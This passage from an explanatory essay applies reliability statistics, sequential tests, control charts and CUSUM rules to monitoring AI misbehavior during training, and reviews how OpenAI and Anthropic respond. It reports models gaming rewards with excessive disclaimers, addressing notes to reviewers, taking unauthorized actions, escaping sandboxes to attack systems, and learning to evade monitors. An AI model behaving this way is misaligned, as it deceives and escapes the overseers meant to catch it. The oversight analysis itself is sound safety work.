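
The failure rate in this example has almost certainly fallen. If it had been constant, each of the 20 events would have had a 10% chance of landing in the first million rollouts, and ten or more would have landed there in only about one in 140,000 runs. The speed of the decline is much less certain. The exact 95% interval for β runs from 0.14 to 0.57, which implies a total of 38 to 270 events after a billion rollouts.

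It helps to record when each event happened, not just the totals at two moments. NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* reprints part of Crow's example set of 56 failures. A curve drawn through only the first and tenth failures predicts 27 failures by the time the fiftieth occurred. The standard estimate of β, which uses the times of all the first ten failures, predicts 47.

The NASA paper also notes that the failure rate in Crow's data fell quickly and then stayed constant for most of the test. Under a power law with β below 1, the rate would have kept falling. If the rate in the worked example stopped falling at ten million rollouts, when it was 0.6 per million, the run would have about 620 events by a billion rollouts, instead of the 80 expected under the power law.

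### What would break the curve

Duane's failure rates fell because engineers kept fixing the machines. Reinforcement learning fixes only failures that lower reward, so we have no general reason to expect β below 1. The handbook also applies the model only within a single test phase, and a training run can pass through many phases.

Adding new tasks is the simplest way to break the curve's forecast. Suppose the laboratory adds a task type after 100 million rollouts, and it makes up 1% of the rest of the run. If its misbehavior rate is 1 in 10,000, the new task type will add about 900 events by a billion rollouts, more than ten times the total the curve forecast. A new reward can reverse the curve's direction, as it did for the small model that leaked data more often once it was rewarded for following instructions. In both cases the laboratory knows when the change happened and can start a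 new curve there.

Past failure rates can't predict when an agent will learn a new skill. The Road Runner agent had died rarely for 16 million frames before it learned to wait in the corner, and no curve fitted to those frames would have predicted the jump that followed. Reinforcement can also make a rate grow faster than a power law. In the earlier example where the odds of a cheat grew tenfold every 100 steps, the expected total is 2.2 cheats after 200 steps and 22 after 300. A power law through those totals forecasts 114 cheats by step 400, about half the true expected total of 222.

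### Why repeated looks mislead

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst looks at the data once. If the analyst instead looks ten times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Ten tests on separate data would give 40%, but here each look reuses the data from earlier looks. With enough looks, a false alarm becomes practically certain. The 19% figure applies to large counts. Repeated looks also raise the false-alarm rate of exact tests on a handful of events, but often by less, because that rate starts well below 5%.

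If the laboratory knows it will look ten times, it can test at about the 1% level each time, which brings the overall rate back to 5%. Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed during the Second World War, needs no fixed schedule. It compares two candidate rates after every observation. For an acceptable rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁, the ratio of the probabilities that they give to *k* events in *n* rollouts is about

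(p₁/p₀)^k · e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)).

The test stops when one rate makes the data 19 times as likely as the other, which keeps both kinds of error near 5%. If p₀ is one in a million and p₁ is ten in a million, each event multiplies the likelihood ratio of p₁ to p₀ by 10, and each stretch of 250,000 rollouts without an event divides it by about 9.5. The test therefore accepts the higher rate if two events occur in the first 185,000 rollouts, and the lower rate after 327,000 rollouts with no events.

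A *confidence sequence* does the same for intervals. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one moment chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each rollout, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so the analyst can stop at any time. The intervals have to be wider to achieve this. After ten million clean rollouts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million, while one standard confidence sequence, built by averaging the ratio above over many possible values of p₁, gives 5.4 in 10 million.

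Neither method is designed for a rate that changes during the run. Someone who ran Wald's test on Road Runner would have accepted the low death rate and stopped watching long before the agent discovered the corner.

### Charts for rare events

Factories and hospitals use *control charts* to notice when a steady process changes. An ordinary chart plots the number of events in each period and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the mean. This works badly for rare events. With a rate of one in a million and batches of 250,000 rollouts, the mean is 0.25 and the upper limit is 1.75, so any batch with two or more events raises an alarm. That happens in about one batch in 38 even when the rate hasn't changed. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can never show an improvement.

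Counting over longer periods makes false alarms less likely but delays real ones. In a guide to its software, SAS gives the example of needle injuries at a hospital. Grouping the injuries into four-week periods removed a false signal, but staff then got new data only every four weeks.

*SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends plotting the number of opportunities between events instead. At a constant rate *p*, these gaps follow an exponential distribution (Kumar and Chakraborti, 2017), so the chance of a gap shorter than *g* rollouts is 1 − e^(−pg). If *p* is one in a million, a gap under 1,350 rollouts and a gap over 6.6 million each have a chance of about 0.135%, the usual standard for each side of a control chart. A gap over 6.6 million could mean that the failure rate has fallen or that the monitor has stopped working.

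A single gap contains little information, however. If the rate rises tenfold, only 1.3% of gaps are shorter than 1,350 rollouts, so the chart takes 75 events, or 7.5 million rollouts, on average to raise an alarm. An analyst looking at the whole chart would probably notice much sooner that short gaps were clustering, and a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) provides a formal rule for detecting this.

### An alarm rule with its costs

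A CUSUM is a running score. After each batch, the laboratory adds the number of events, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Without the reset, a long clean stretch would push the score so far below zero that it would hide a later rise.

For batches of 250,000 rollouts, an acceptable rate of one in a million and a feared rate of ten in a million, the right allowance is close to 1. This follows from Wald's ratio, where one event and 250,000 clean rollouts roughly cancel. The rule is then

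score = max(0, previous score + events in this batch − 1), with an alarm at 4.

Batches with 0, 2, 1, 3 and 2 events would give scores of 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the last would raise the alarm. The average wait for an alarm, which StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* uses to set the alarm level, can be calculated exactly by treating the possible scores as the states of a Markov chain:

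| True rate | Average rollouts before an alarm | Expected events by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (acceptable) | 8.9 billion | 8,900 |
| 2 in a million | 158 million | 316 |
| 5 in a million | 3 million | 15 |
| 10 in a million | 800,000 | 8 |

In a run of a billion rollouts at the acceptable rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 11%. Raising the alarm level to 5 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays the detection of a tenfold rise by less than 200,000 rollouts, which seems worthwhile. The rule is slow to detect a doubling of the rate, taking 158 million rollouts. A lower allowance would detect a doubling sooner but make false alarms more common, unless the alarm level were also raised.

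These figures assume that reviewers confirm every event and that events are independent. If the laboratory counts unreviewed flags, the acceptable rate has to include false flags. If agents copy one another, a single cheat with four copies in the same batch raises the score from 0 to 4. This is a false alarm about the underlying rate, but the laboratory would still want to know about it.

### What laboratories do during training

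OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, lists training monitoring among the company's ways of understanding how models behave, along with monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the company's alarm rule. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its layered monitoring system surfacing a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the flag is false.

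In control-chart terms, this sets the alarm level at one event, and whoever wants to continue the run must justify doing so. That suits acts so severe that one is too many. It doesn't prevent further events immediately, since one unit of DeepSeek's infrastructure would start about 125,000 new sandboxes in the hour that the two steps can take. It also requires a very low false-positive rate. At three million rollouts a day, one false alarm per million rollouts would mean three interruptions daily. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

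OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were not responses to a failure rate. The two-week pause in the summer followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run with tools. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments, attacks on their boundaries by the company's strongest models, and the resumption of frontier training with stronger defenses.

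*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) reports that the company rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments that taught them, and resumed training.

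By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them and had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairs. But human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

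After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it did this to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. It had argued earlier that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails.

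Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, to see what its checks might be preventing. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This supports removing such environments early, although the model was much more heavily exposed to them than it would be in an ordinary run.

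No laboratory appears to have published a rule for pausing training when misbehavior reaches a measured rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical level of capability, however often it misbehaves. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on a single event, and Anthropic's rollback depended on what its staff saw in the transcripts. The lack of a numerical threshold is reasonable for severe acts, because measuring a rate would mean waiting for more of them. A threshold is feasible for more common behavior such as rewarded cheating, since Anthropic already samples it at every training step. It would also let outsiders check whether a laboratory had followed its own rule.

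### How an intervention changes the count

Pausing a run or fixing a problem changes how later failure rates should be interpreted. The simplest distortion arises when a laboratory pauses at the first event and estimates the rate as one divided by the number of rollouts so far. For an act with a true rate of one in a million, the average estimate is nearly 14 times too high, mostly because the first event comes very early in a few runs and produces an enormous estimate. The median estimate is only about 1.4 times too high.

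Fixes tend to look more effective than they are because laboratories make them after bad stretches. Suppose a run averages one event a day at a constant rate, and the team intervenes after any day with four or more events. Such a day happens by chance about once in 53 days. If the fix does nothing, the next day will still average one event, which looks like at least a fourfold improvement.

After a rollback, a run has two event counts, one that includes the discarded days and one that leaves them out. Suppose a run has five events a day for 60 days, plus three discarded days with 200 events each. All 900 events count toward the risk of carrying out the run, because they show what harm the agents could have done. Only 300 belong to the final model's history, so they are the better guide to that model, and its growth curve should leave out the discarded rollouts.

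Repairs can also change what the curve counts. Groebel, in a draft for a reliability engineering wiki, considers a test that stops at each new type of failure until engineers have fixed it. If the fixes work, every recorded failure is the first of its type, and the curve forecasts how many new types will appear. The same applies to a laboratory that patches each exploit as it finds it, so its count is weak evidence of how often the model would use an exploit left unpatched.

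Blocking similarly reduces the number of harmful events, even if the model is just as willing to cause them. When a monitor ends an episode at the first forbidden action, it prevents the acts that would have followed.

Misbehavior is hardest to detect when the model learns to avoid the monitor. If reinforcement reduces the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 9%, the confirmed count falls tenfold while the misbehavior continues at the same rate. Anthropic modified its new training classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A laboratory can check for evasion by keeping a second monitor whose output never affects rewards or interrupts episodes, and by having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts throughout the run. If the first monitor's count falls and the second's does not, the model has probably learned to hide the behavior from the first.
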